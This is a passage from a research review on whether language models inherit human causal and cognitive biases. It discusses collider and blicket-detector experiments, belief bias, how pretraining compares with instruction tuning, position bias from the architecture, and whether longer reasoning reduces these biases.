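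A low background is not always better, either. A doctor who knows two common causes of a fever should allow for a third. Dettki and colleagues warn that strict rule-following could fail in real settings where uncertainty is unavoidable. They also acknowledge that their prompts did not specify whether to consider unmentioned causes. Some prompts began by asking the reader to assume a world that "works like this", and a reader could fairly take that as a complete description. People and models may simply have interpreted the instructions differently.

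The same tendency could plausibly make models miss hidden confounders. A model that treats a description as complete might not account for stone size when a table of kidney treatments leaves it out. But the study does not test this, because its background factor acts only on the effect, whereas stone size also influenced the choice of treatment. A background factor that is unrelated to the named causes makes the effect more common, but it cannot create a misleading correlation between a cause and the effect. The strength a model assigns to the background factor therefore does not show whether it would look for confounders in a medical study.

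Every question also states what causes what, so the model never has to decide whether a correlation is causal. Success on these questions is therefore compatible with GPT-4.1's tendency to add causal claims to abstracts that contained none.

The Markov measure is more closely related to confounding, and the students' violations may have been reasonable. Someone who suspects that economic growth produces both bigger cities and less interest in religion should expect the two to occur together, and that answer would count as a Markov violation. The instructions in the thesis stated that each cause could bring about the effect independently, which describes how the causes act but doesn't strictly rule out that they tend to coincide. Some of the students may have been allowing for a hidden common cause, as a careful reader of an observational study should. Asking them why they linked the causes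 would help to settle this.

A direct test would give models a correlation without mentioning the confounder and record whether they ask about one. Comparing those results with each model's fitted background would show whether the two tendencies are correlated.

### Whether the errors were there to inherit

These results are evidence against the idea that training on human text passes on human biases wholesale. All these models learned from such text, yet most of them explain away more than the students do and keep the causes separate. How strong this evidence is depends on whether the text contains these errors.

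People overstate causes in writing, so any corpus with enough research papers and health news will contain this error. The collider errors, by contrast, appeared in the numbers people chose on a slider. People who write about a burglar alarm rarely record how likely they thought a burglary was before and after they heard about the earthquake. If the error seldom appears in text, a model has little opportunity to learn it, however often people make it.

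Davis and Rehder's "mutation sampler" (2020), a theory of the human errors, fits this explanation. It assumes that people answer such questions by imagining specific situations. They start with everything present or everything absent, then change one detail at a time, moving more often to situations that are likely under the causal story. The share of imagined situations that contain C1 gives the right probability if people take enough steps, but after only a few, the starting points influence it too much. The causes are both present in one starting point and both absent in the other, so they seem to be linked.

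When Dettki, Lake and colleagues fitted this theory to the answers, the students' answers corresponded to about four steps. In the first version of the study, the language models' answers corresponded to two to five steps, much like people's. In the conference version, they corresponded to 26 to 44, and for every language model except GPT-3.5 the theory fitted no better than a simpler model without it. If the theory is right, people make these errors because they stop imagining too soon, and a language model that learns from what people write need not share that limit on mental effort.

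The models may also have learned the right answers from text. Textbooks explain the burglar alarm, and psychology papers describe both errors along with the correct reasoning. Rehder and Waldmann's paper could be in the training data. Nonsense names make the original stories harder to recognise, but the problem still has two causes that can each produce one effect. The thesis adds that developers may have trained some models on problems with meaningless variable names, and the companies do not disclose their training data. If the models did learn the answers from text, they would still have learned their reasoning from human writing, but from explanations of the errors rather than examples of people making them.

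The study covers only one causal structure, and models don't avoid human errors on every task. When the task is to find out which objects set off a machine, some models resemble adults much more closely.

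## Finding out which objects set off a machine

In the collider questions, models were told that each cause could produce the effect by itself. In the blicket detector task, people and models have to work out how the causes combine. A blicket detector is a machine that lights up when certain objects, called blickets, are on it. The machine follows either an either/or rule, where any one blicket turns it on, or a both-together rule, where all the blickets must be on it at once.

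Developmental psychologists designed the task for children, who did better than adults at one part of it. According to *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions*, both children and adults initially assume that a combination of blocks is a less likely cause than individual blocks. When a demonstration showed that only a combination worked, children applied this to new blocks much more often than adults did. When individual blocks worked, the two groups did equally well. Researchers found the same pattern among low-income children and adults in Peru.

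Language models seem to share the adults' preference. In *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that models had more trouble with the both-together rule, and suggested that the models had learned this preference from text written by adults.

### Three objects and two rules

Kosoy, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models*, used three objects, A, B and C, of which A and B were blickets. These are the results of every possible test:

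| On the machine | Either/or rule | Both-together rule |
|---|---|---|
| A | Lit | Dark |
| B | Lit | Dark |
| C | Dark | Dark |
| A and B | Lit | Lit |
| A and C | Lit | Dark |
| B and C | Lit | Dark |
| A, B and C | Lit | Lit |

Someone who knows that A and B are the blickets can tell the rules apart by testing any combination that contains exactly one of them. Testing C alone, A with B, or all three objects reveals nothing about the rule.

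A player usually has to find the blickets too. Suppose that two of the three objects are blickets. There are three possible pairs and two possible rules, which makes six hypotheses. If A and B together light the machine, four remain: the either/or rule with any pair, or the both-together rule with A and B. If A alone then fails to light the machine, the blickets are either B and C under the either/or rule or A and B under the both-together rule. Testing B alone would show which is right, but a player who assumes the either/or rule may skip that test and conclude that B alone lit the machine.

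Researchers disagree about whether the both-together rule is harder to discover. Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* that it takes more evidence, because seeing A and B light the machine together does not show whether one alone would have been enough. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that a program that always chose the most informative test solved both kinds of problem every time, in a similar number of moves.

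The two views are compatible because the difficulty depends on where the player starts. A combination lights the machine under the both-together rule exactly when the remaining objects would fail to light it under the either/or rule. Removing objects from a full machine is therefore as informative under one rule as adding them to an empty machine under the other. In the example with six hypotheses, a player who starts with a single object and then chooses the best tests needs an average of 2.3 tests for an either/or machine and 3 for a both-together machine. If the player starts with a pair, the averages swap. People and models that start with single objects will find the both-together rule harder even without a preference for either rule.

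### What the 2025 study found

GX-Chen and colleagues turned the task into a text game with four or eight objects, two of them blickets. At each step, the model put one object on the machine or took one off, and read whether the light was on. It had up to 32 steps and could stop early. It then saw the full record and answered whether each object was a blicket. A trial counted as correct only if every answer was right, so random guessing had a 1 in 16 chance of success with four objects and 1 in 256 with eight.

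The models included GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemma 3. They generally did worse under the both-together rule, across several wordings of the instructions, and worst when there were also eight objects. They also explored inefficiently. GPT-4o eliminated hypotheses fastest, while Gemma 3 and DeepSeek-R1 sometimes did no better than choosing moves at random.

Poor exploration was only part of the problem. When the researchers gave the models a record of the program's well-chosen tests, all of them did better on the both-together rule, but only DeepSeek-R1 came close to a perfect score. GPT-4o still did worse on it than on the either/or rule. The record ruled out every hypothesis except the true one, so no prior expectation could justify a wrong answer. However, the both-together records may have been harder to read. Under the either/or rule, one line showing that an object lit the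 machine by itself is enough to identify a blicket, while the both-together rule always requires comparing lines.

To compare models with people, GX-Chen and colleagues copied an earlier experiment with adults and four-year-olds. A demonstration first suggested either that one object was enough to light the machine (the either/or rule) or that it took two (the both-together rule). New objects were then placed on the same machine: A alone left it dark three times, B alone left it dark, and A with C lit it. Nobody tried C alone, so C might work by itself or only with A. Calling A a blicket therefore suggests that someone assumes the both-together rule. After a demonstration of that rule, the four-year-olds tended to call A a blicket, while adults and most of the models still leaned towards the either/or rule.

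The models had to reply "True" or "False" with no explanation. A model that tends to answer "False", or that interprets "blicket" as an object that sets off the machine by itself, would give the same answers as one biased toward the either/or rule. The researchers also tried a mathematical definition of a blicket in the main game, so a misunderstanding of the word is less likely there.

### Listing the possibilities first

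GX-Chen and colleagues reduced the gap without retraining the models. They had a model propose hypotheses about the blickets and the rule, discarded duplicates, and treated the rest as equally likely. The model then chose actions to eliminate as many hypotheses as possible and updated the list after each result.

In the six-hypothesis example, suppose a model proposes each either/or hypothesis 30% of the time and each both-together hypothesis 3.3% of the time. The both-together rule starts with a total probability of 10%, which rises to 50% once all six hypotheses are on the list with equal weight. But a particular both-together hypothesis comes up only once in 30 proposals on average, so the model may need to make many. In the experiment, the models did better with more distinct hypotheses, and with enough of them they did as well under the both-together rule as under the either/or rule,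 even with eight objects.

The models could therefore use the both-together rule once it was on the list. Naming the rules in the prompt may have a similar effect. In *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning*, Alderete, Benthall and colleagues (2026) told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the machine might follow either rule, and the model identified the blickets and the rule in every standard trial. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 is newer than the models in the 2025 study, and the 2026 study had no prompt that left the rules unnamed.

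Claude could also abandon a both-together rule that had worked. In another version of the task, after the machine had lit up three times, the rule changed without warning so that a single different object turned it on. Without extra software, Claude gave 14 wrong answers in 110 attempts. In 12 of those 14, it had stopped testing right after the third success, before any result could reveal the change.

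### Letting adults run their own tests

In earlier experiments, adults who were shown a fixed series of tests did badly with the both-together rule. Samiei and colleagues recruited 306 adults and let a third of them test any combination of four objects for as long as they liked. Each person in a second group watched one active player's tests and results, so both saw the same evidence. Under the both-together rule, 69% of the active players identified the right objects, compared with 45% of the watchers. When asked to choose between the two rules, 82% of the active players and 69% of the watchers were right.

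The remaining participants proposed tests but saw the results of someone else's. Only 12% of them found the right objects under the both-together rule. Planning tests was evidently not enough, though keeping track of their own tests while seeing the results of another person's may also have confused them.

Active testing did not close the gap between the rules. This table shows how often active adults and six models identified both the objects and the rule:

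| | Either/or rule | Both-together rule | Average tests when successful, both-together rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 94% | 67% | 11.2 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 92% | 10.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 96% | 63% | 10.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79% | 42% | 13.8 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 100% | 33% | 8.0 |
| o4-mini | 75% | 25% | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 46% | 4% | 12.0 |

GPT-5 mini did about as well as the average adult, and GPT-5 did better. Both needed slightly fewer tests than the average successful adult. Samiei and colleagues conclude that models often explore less efficiently than people, but this is mainly true compared with the best participants, six people selected for having got everything right, who needed 8.5 tests. The model percentages are rough because each comes from 24 trials that repeated the same six arrangements four times.

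Every model did worse under the both-together rule. The difference was 67 percentage points for DeepSeek Reasoner, compared with 27 for adults. Stopping testing too early could explain part of the difference. DeepSeek Reasoner and o4-mini used few tests even when they succeeded, and a player who begins with single objects needs more tests for this rule.

Adults also ran fewer tests on either/or machines, 6.4 on average against 9.6, which is sensible when the answer becomes clear sooner. This weakens another of GX-Chen and colleagues' arguments. They took it as a sign of bias that models explored less under the either/or rule, because the 85 children Kosoy and colleagues tested explored about equally under both rules.

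### Tests that can only confirm a guess

A player can also waste tests by checking only what a favourite hypothesis predicts. In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4 and 6 followed a hidden rule, and let them propose other triples to learn whether these fitted. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Many people proposed triples that matched their first guess, such as 8, 10 and 12 if they suspected consecutive even numbers, and only six got the rule right the first time they announced one.

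Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, gave similar problems to eleven models. They divided the number of tests that should fail if the model's current guess was right by the number that should pass. The ratio ranged from 0.14 to 0.72, so every model favoured tests that fitted its guess. Models with higher ratios tended to find the rule more often.

Two instructions that psychologists had developed for people helped some of the models. "Think-in-Opposites" tells the model to pick a property of its last triple and make a new triple with the opposite property. "Dual-Goal" asks it to find two rules, one for triples that fit and one for those that don't. For the six models that reasoned before answering, such instructions raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%. The paper's summary reports these figures, but they don't match the results for the five models that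 answered directly. For those five, Think-in-Opposites raised the average from 19% to 25%, and Dual-Goal lowered it to 13%.

The Think-in-Opposites instruction also helped with blickets, raising Qwen3-32B's success rate from 57% to 86% when the model reasoned before answering. Jhaveri and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen models on tests that models had proposed in the number task when given this instruction. Fine-tuning improved performance on blickets even without the instruction, but less than giving the instruction directly did.

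This habit does not explain the either/or preference. A player who wrongly believes in the either/or rule expects A alone to light the machine, so they might try A to confirm the guess and discover the mistake instead. The same is true of every combination in the three-object table for which the two rules predict different results. A player who wrongly believes in the both-together rule, and tries only combinations they expect to work, will test A with B and then all three objects, and never discover the error. Seeking confirmation is therefore more likely to leave a wrong both-together guess uncorrected than a wrong either/or one. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge the general point that a test chosen to confirm a guess can still refute it when the true rule is narrower.

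### A copied bias or a reasonable expectation

GX-Chen and colleagues based their suggestion about adult text on the resemblance between models and adults, and did not change any training data. Either/or causes may be more common in the world, in which case people would learn to expect them from experience and models from accurate text. The children's results fit this explanation, because four-year-olds have read very little and still begin by favouring individual causes.

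*Comparing Machines and Children* (2023) makes a related suggestion about LaMDA, an older Google model that did badly on all four versions of the blicket task with these two rules. It contrasts seeking out evidence with assuming "the causal structures that are most frequently reported in language". Writers tend to name one cause and leave out the conditions it depends on, as in "the match started the fire", which doesn't mention the oxygen. Text could therefore make causes that work alone seem more common than they are, even if every report is true and no writer reasoned badly.

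A reasonable expectation should still give way to clear evidence. Suppose someone thinks the either/or rule is nine times as likely as the both-together rule, and that the machine gives a wrong result in 5% of tests. In the demonstration of the both-together rule, every object fails alone and one pair lights the machine once. The best either/or explanation is that none of the objects is a blicket and the light came on by mistake. The results are about 19 times less likely under this explanation than under the both-together one. The odds are then 19 to 9 in favour of the both-together rule, which gives it a probability of 68%. A second demonstration would raise this to about 98%. Adults and models that still prefer the either/or rule are using the evidence properly only if they started with a stronger expectation than this, treat the machine as less reliable, or treat the rule as possibly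 not carrying over to new objects.

An experiment could separate a copied bias from a reasonable expectation by training small models from scratch on invented reports of people testing machines. The researchers would independently vary the share of machines that follow the either/or rule and how often writers conclude "either/or" when their own tests prove otherwise. They would then test the models on new machines, some with ambiguous results and some with conclusive ones. A model with a reasonable expectation should favour the rule that was more common in its training text when the results are ambiguous, but answer correctly when they are conclusive. A model that has copied the writers' bias should get conclusive cases wrong more often as the writers' error rate rises, even if most of the machines in its training text followed the both-together rule.

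*BabyReasoningBench* (2026), a set of tests for small language models based on experiments with children, includes a blicket task but does not compare the two rules. Adding that comparison would help. However, training a model on speech addressed to children would not remove adult influence, because adults produce most of it.

An experiment that is simpler to run would use existing models and start the game with every object on the machine. Under the both-together rule, removing either blicket would turn off the light. If models found this version as easy as an ordinary either/or game, their trouble with the both-together rule would come largely from starting with an empty machine.

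## Where in training the biases arise, and whether longer reasoning removes them

If models learned to expect either/or causes from text that adults wrote, they learned it in pretraining. But most models in these experiments also went through instruction tuning, and often reinforcement learning, and either stage could add or remove errors. Researchers have tried to separate the effects of these stages, but mostly for biases unrelated to causal reasoning, so their results are only indirect evidence about causal shortcuts.

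### Belief bias in people and base models

Belief bias is a useful test case because researchers have looked for it in people, base models and tuned models. Consider two arguments:

- All dogs are animals, and some animals are brown, so some dogs are brown.
- All dogs are animals, and some animals are cats, so some dogs are cats.

The two arguments have the same form, and both are invalid because the animals in the second premise need not include any dogs. People still tend to accept the first and reject the second. In a 1983 experiment by the psychologist Jonathan Evans and colleagues, people accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90% of the time.

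*Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024), the journal version of the 2022 paper that used "kleegs" and "feps", compared people with several Google models and GPT-3.5. Both people and models judged arguments more accurately when the right answer agreed with their beliefs. They also tended to get the same arguments wrong, even after the researchers controlled for whether each argument was valid and its conclusion believable. This fits the idea that models copied people's judgements.

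The models matched people less closely on a harder puzzle by Peter Wason. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with D on one side has 3 on the other. Testing the rule requires turning over D and 7, but people often choose D and 3. The larger models generally did better than people. When they were wrong, they more often picked a card like F, which the rule doesn't cover.

Instruction-tuned and base models did not differ consistently in how much content affected their answers, so pretraining alone can produce belief bias. The bias could come from people's faulty judgements or from the large amount of believable text. Lampinen and colleagues suggest changing the training data to find out which.

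### Scores that rise after tuning

A study of smaller and older models pointed the other way. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Instructed to Bias*, found little bias in base models and much more after instruction tuning. They measured it as a difference between two sets of questions:

bias score = share choosing the target answer (treatment) − share choosing it (control)

Only the treatment questions contain something that should trigger the bias. If a model chooses the target answer in 90% of treatment questions and 70% of control questions, it scores 0.20, the difference between the two rates. For belief bias, the target is the correct answer. The treatment arguments are about familiar things, and their conclusions are believable when valid and unbelievable when invalid. The control arguments use nonsense words.

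| | Valid arguments, before tuning | Valid, after | Invalid arguments, before tuning | Invalid, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.65 |
| T5 | −0.03 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.39 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.31 |

The certainty effect, a preference for a sure $3,000 over an 80% chance of $4,000, also grew in all three families. Results were mixed for a third bias, in which adding a clearly inferior product to a list changes which of the other products a model prefers.

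A score near zero does not show that a base model was free of belief bias, because a model that called every argument valid would give the same answers in both sets and score zero too. The researchers also measured base and tuned models differently. They compared the probabilities of fixed answers for base models, but usually read the generated text of tuned ones. Some of the rise may come from tuned models attempting a task the base models could not yet do.

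High scores are also ambiguous, because the treatment set contains no arguments in which belief and logic conflict. A model that reasons better about dogs than about kleegs would get the same positive score as one that ignores logic and goes by believability. Lampinen and colleagues did include such conflicts, so their evidence for belief bias in base models is stronger than this evidence against it.

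Tuning does seem to bring out some other biases. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) examined seven biases that can be triggered by cues in the prompt, such as an answer suggested by the user. Base models almost never followed the cues. The paper located a direction in the tuned models' internal activity that affects whether they follow a cue. Base models had a weak version of this direction, clearest for suggested answers, and tuning made it three to five times as strong.

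### Swapping the instruction data

Comparing a base model with its tuned version cannot show whether the tuning data created a bias or only made an existing one visible. Itay Itzhak, Yonatan Belinkov and Gabriel Stanovsky, who also worked on *Instructed to Bias*, addressed this in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. They tuned each of two pretrained models, OLMo and T5, on each of two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan. Tulu-2 consists of conversations between users and assistants, and Flan combines more than 1,000 language tasks.

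The two models tuned on Tulu-2 should have similar biases if the instruction data determine them, while the two versions of OLMo should have similar biases if pretraining does. Because chance also affects the result, the researchers repeated each combination with three random seeds, making 12 tuned models. Some biases varied a lot with the seed. Status-quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are, was −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 in three versions of OLMo that differed only in their seed.

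They tested every model for 32 biases. Thirty came from a benchmark that Simon Malberg and colleagues published in 2024, which tests each bias in 200 business scenarios. The other two were the certainty effect and belief bias. In the benchmark's anchoring test, a manager decides what share of some resource to use. The treatment version first asks whether the manager intends to use more than 74%, and a biased model then chooses a higher share than it would without that question.

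Belief bias on valid arguments was a natural choice because the developers' own tuned versions of the two models differed so much. OLMo scored −0.32 after tuning on Tulu-2, and T5 scored 0.50 after tuning on Flan. These are the scores for the 12 new models, with one figure for each seed:

| | Tuned on Tulu-2 | Tuned on Flan |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo | −0.14, −0.26, −0.20 | −0.31, −0.31, −0.06 |
| T5 | 0.09, 0.10, 0.06 | 0.09, 0.11, 0.11 |

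Swapping the datasets made little difference to this bias. All six OLMo scores are negative and all six T5 scores are positive, regardless of dataset.

To compare all the biases at once, they treated each model's scores as a point in a space with one dimension per bias. They then asked which grouping put similar models together, using a measure called the silhouette score:

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

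Here a is a model's average distance from the others in its group, and b is its average distance from the models in the other group. The score, averaged over all models, is 1 for tight, well-separated groups and around 0 for overlapping ones. Grouping the models by pretraining gave 0.104, by instruction data 0.028, and at random 0.014. A clustering algorithm given no information about the models' training also split them into two groups with a score of 0.104.

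The researchers found the same pattern in six models that other groups had tuned from Llama 2 and Mistral. This time they used the scores for individual scenarios. Grouping the models by pretraining gave 0.096, and grouping them by instruction data gave 0.014.

They did not mark this second result as statistically significant, but their test could hardly have shown that it was. The test compared the real grouping with random relabellings, and the real grouping had to beat 95% of them to count as significant. There are only ten ways to split six models into two groups of three, so about 10% of random relabellings reproduce the real grouping.

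### What "pretraining" includes

The swap is good evidence that tuned models keep some of the biases, or lack of biases, of the model they started from. It is much weaker evidence that the biases came from human text, because OLMo and T5 differ in more than their training text. OLMo learned by predicting the next token, while T5 learned by filling in gaps and can use words both before and after each position in its input. They also differ in size. Any of these differences could explain why the two groups differ in bias.

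Llama 2 and Mistral are a better pair in this respect, because they have similar designs and both predict the next token. They still differ in some architectural details, and Mistral's developers have not published its corpus. Separating the effects of the training text from those of the architecture would require training one design on several corpora, which the researchers ruled out as too expensive.

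The groups of models overlap heavily. Models with the same pretraining were on average about 11% closer to each other than to the rest, compared with 4% for models that shared instruction data. When the researchers used individual scenarios instead of one score per bias, the gap narrowed to 0.066 for shared pretraining against 0.034 for shared instruction data, and both groupings were better than chance.

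The tuning method may also have exaggerated the role of pretraining. To save computing power, the researchers used only about 2% of Flan and a technique called LoRA, which leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a smaller set of added ones. T5 scored about 0.10 for belief bias on valid arguments after this lighter tuning, compared with 0.50 for the developers' version. The experiment also didn't include reinforcement learning, which plays a large part in current assistants.

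The opposite signs are hard to explain by inheritance, because both models should have moved in the human direction if they had absorbed belief bias from human writers. But the negative score doesn't mean that OLMo had acquired a reversed belief bias. On invalid arguments, where the target answer is "invalid", the developers' tuned OLMo scored 0.53, higher than T5's 0.39. OLMo therefore called familiar arguments valid less often than nonsense ones in both tests, by 32 percentage points for believable conclusions and 53 for unbelievable ones.

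A model that readily accepts arguments about nonsense but judges arguments about real things more strictly would behave this way. It could also have ordinary belief bias, which would help explain why the drop was larger for unbelievable conclusions. Lampinen and colleagues saw part of this pattern in Chinchilla and GPT-3.5, which labeled nonsense arguments valid whether or not they were.

None of the 32 biases is about inferring a cause from a correlation. The closest are the illusion of control, which is overestimating one's influence on events, and self-serving bias, which is crediting oneself for successes and blaming circumstances for failures. For these two, the paper's seed-by-seed scores give no sign that pretraining mattered more:

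| Average score | OLMo | T5 | Flan | Tulu-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illusion of control | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Self-serving bias | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.08 |

The instruction data made at least as much difference as the pretrained model, but neither difference is reliable. One version of T5 scored 0.40 for the illusion of control, while two others with the same training scored about zero.

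The swap experiment does not show that models inherit cognitive biases from human errors in pretraining text, though the survey by Song and colleagues cites it as support for that claim. The researchers who ran the experiment never examined the text for errors. They list the composition of the corpus as one of several possible sources of the biases, along with how developers filter it and divide it into tokens.

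In newer models, even a bias that comes from pretraining text may not have come directly from people. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* notes that Qwen2.5's developers used earlier instruction-tuned models to filter its pretraining data and write some of it. A bias that tuning added to those earlier models could have entered Qwen2.5's pretraining data.

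### Order effects without biased text

Architecture is a plausible source for one family of biases, those that depend on the order of information. Causal masking, which hides later tokens from earlier ones, favours the start of the input, and *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* explains how. Suppose that an input has three tokens and that each divides its attention equally between itself and everything before it. After one layer of the network, the third token's representation contains equal parts of all three. In the second layer, it draws on representations that already contain the first token, so the shares change:

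| Share in the third token's representation | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one layer | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| After two layers | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| After three layers | 79% | 18% | 4% |

The paper proves that, in a simplified network made only of attention layers, the first token's share approaches 100% as layers are added, whatever the words mean.

Its experiments trained small networks to find the label of a matching item in a list of eight. In the training data, the matching item was equally likely to be anywhere in the list, but the trained networks were more accurate when it came early. Adding layers strengthened this bias. Since the positions were balanced, the bias could not have come from the training data.

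Training data can still shape a position bias. When the matching item was always first or last in training, networks with information about token positions did well at both ends and badly in the middle. They did not show this pattern after training on balanced data. Human text could therefore strengthen a position bias that the architecture already favours, for example by putting important information at the beginning. The position heuristic that Joshi and colleagues found in Llama 2 might come from both the architecture and the training data.

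Large models often show order effects. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave opinion questions to GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. All three chose the first option in 77% to 79% of cases, compared with the 37% expected from random choice. The researchers suggest that the results are similar across models because of architecture, but the models also had similar kinds of training text and tuning, which could explain the similarity too.

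Prompts designed to reduce bias made the choices less dependent on position, raising the researchers' measure of independence by 40.5 percentage points. So even if the architecture favours the first option, the model can still choose another. But similar prompts slightly worsened judgement biases such as anchoring.

### More reasoning and about as much bias

Psychologists often attribute biases to quick, intuitive thinking that slower thought can correct. If the same is true of language models, those that reason at length should be less biased. Kraishan (2026) tested this in *The Long Road to the Same Answer* by comparing reasoning models with similar non-reasoning ones in the Claude, GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen families. The test used 30 scenarios from Malberg's benchmark, five for each of six biases.

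Each model answered every version of a scenario ten times by choosing an option on a numbered scale. The bias score is the difference between the average answers to the treatment and control versions, divided by the distance between the scale's endpoints. If an anchor moved the average answer from option 4 to option 6 on an 11-point scale, the score would be 2/10 = 0.20. A positive score means the model's answers moved in the same direction as people's do.

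In absolute value, the reasoning models' bias scores were 0.031 higher on average than the non-reasoning models' scores, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.010 to 0.074. The interval includes zero, so this is not evidence that reasoning increases bias, but it does suggest that any reduction is small. The non-reasoning models in the GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen families had average scores between 0.24 and 0.29, so a reduction of 0.010 would be about 4%.

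The direction of the biases was more surprising:

| Bias | What people tend to do | Average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Move an estimate towards an irrelevant number | 0.163 | 0.111 to 0.215 |
| Availability | Judge events likelier if examples come to mind easily | −0.035 | −0.068 to 0.005 |
| Escalation of commitment | Persist with a failing project because of past investment | −0.070 | −0.119 to −0.031 |
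| Confirmation bias | Favour information that fits an existing belief | −0.139 | −0.249 to −0.043 |
| Framing | Choose differently when the same facts are worded differently | −0.336 | −0.403 to −0.245 |
| Loss aversion | Weigh losses more heavily than equal gains | −0.586 | −0.914 to 0.031 |

Only anchoring shifted the models' answers in the same direction as people's. Because five scenarios per bias is a small sample, Kraishan considers only anchoring and the reversed framing effect reliable after correcting for the number of tests. Even so, four of the biases shifted answers in the opposite direction from people's in all seven models.

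Older models had shown the human framing effect on the same benchmark. In the swap experiment, OLMo's average framing score was about 0.5 and T5's about 0.1. The two studies calculated their scores differently and used different numbers of scenarios, but this should not normally change a score's sign. Kraishan suggests that later training on human preferences may have reversed the effect in newer models. If so, post-training can change this bias much more than the swap experiment implies. But his study did not compare the models with their base versions, so this remains a guess.

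A model that reverses a bias does not necessarily give better answers, because a choice that changes with the wording is inconsistent in either direction. Loss aversion may be an exception, since Kraishan notes that someone who maximised expected value would also appear to reverse it.

The study limited reasoning to 1,024, 4,096 or 8,192 tokens, but Claude averaged only 437 to 620 tokens and GPT-5.1 about 117 at every limit. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 often exceeded the lowest limit, and their reasoning couldn't be turned off. The bias did not reliably shrink in any model as its reasoning got longer, but the study provides no evidence about reasoning beyond about 3,400 tokens.

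Asking the models to repeat every number in the prompt before answering reduced anchoring in all five scenarios. The average reduction was only 0.015, about a tenth of the anchoring effect, and was not quite statistically significant.

### When longer reasoning helps

Other studies found that human-like errors largely disappeared in stronger models. *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models* (Hagendorff and Fabi, 2023) used the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. GPT-3 made errors like these, while ChatGPT and GPT-4 mostly avoided them.

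A human-like error in one model may not survive in its successors, even though they all learned from human text. The later models differed from GPT-3 in more than one way, so it is hard to say what removed the error. The test is also famous, and the training data may have included its answers, though Hagendorff and Fabi interpret the improvement as a gain in ability.

Invented material avoids that problem. Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026), in *DERELAB*, gave models general rules about things with made-up names, then added facts one at a time. A model might learn that things of one kind normally have a certain property, conclude that a "kitylu" has it, and then read that the kitylu is an exception. The researchers measured confirmation bias as:

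bias gap = accuracy after supporting evidence − accuracy after contrary evidence

The measurements included only cases in which the model had already accepted the conclusion. On one type of problem, extended reasoning nearly eliminated Qwen3-32B's error, reducing the gap from 0.670 to 0.008. Both results came from the same model, so the pretraining was identical.

The result did not hold for every reasoning model. GPT-5 mini had a gap of 0.67 on the same problems, although it had almost none on a simpler type. When given contrary evidence, it correctly identified the evidence as weakening the conclusion in 95.4% of cases, but answered correctly about the conclusion itself in only 20.3%.

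The gap may not measure confirmation bias alone. A model would also have a gap of 1 if it always answered "yes" or if it never changed its first answer, whatever the reason. Sadhu and colleagues also did not test humans for comparison, so the gap could come from losing track of a long conversation rather than from a human habit.

Much of the disagreement between the studies could come from the kinds of questions they ask. A model can work out the correct answers to the bat-and-ball question and the kitylu problems from the information given. Step-by-step reasoning gives it a chance to do so, as it did in the collider tasks, and Lampinen and colleagues found that it sometimes helped large models with logic puzzles about unfamiliar things. Kraishan's scenarios ask how much to spend or how likely something seems. No calculation gives the answer, so a longer chain of reasoning may only justify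 the model's first impression.

Only some causal questions can be answered by calculation. A model can work out from a table that a treatment makes no difference, or check whether a claim holds in every causal diagram that fits the data. It cannot calculate how to word a headline, so longer reasoning should help less with causal overstatement than with the first two tasks, though none of these bias studies tested that.

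### Tracing a behaviour to its documents

Tuning experiments can locate a bias in a stage of training but not in particular passages. Researchers who want to find the passages often use influence functions, as *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* did. These estimate how a model's output would change if its developers removed one document from the corpus and trained the model again. Actually retraining a large model once per document would be impossible, so researchers use an approximation:

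influence of z on q = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here z is a training document, q is the text being traced to its source, and L is the loss. The gradient ∇L(z) describes how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss on z. Two texts get a high score if the same changes would make both more probable. H describes how the loss curves around the trained model's parameters, and its inverse adjusts for some changes mattering more than others.

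The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which rarely happens with large models. H is also far too large to compute exactly, so researchers approximate it.

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) checked whether the method finds the right documents. They removed every sentence they could find with a certain property, such as a grammatical pattern or a particular fact, then trained one model on the remaining text and another on the full corpus. When only the second model learned the pattern or fact, they could be fairly confident that it had learned it from the removed sentences. They then counted how many of the ten training sentences with the highest influence scores came from the removed set.

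| What the model had learned | Share of the top ten from the removed set, at best |
|---|---|
| Which quantifiers can follow "there are" | 86% |
| Word order in questions, and words such as "anymore" | 51% |
| Matching "himself" or "herself" to a noun | 30% |
| Facts, general corpus | 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 26% |

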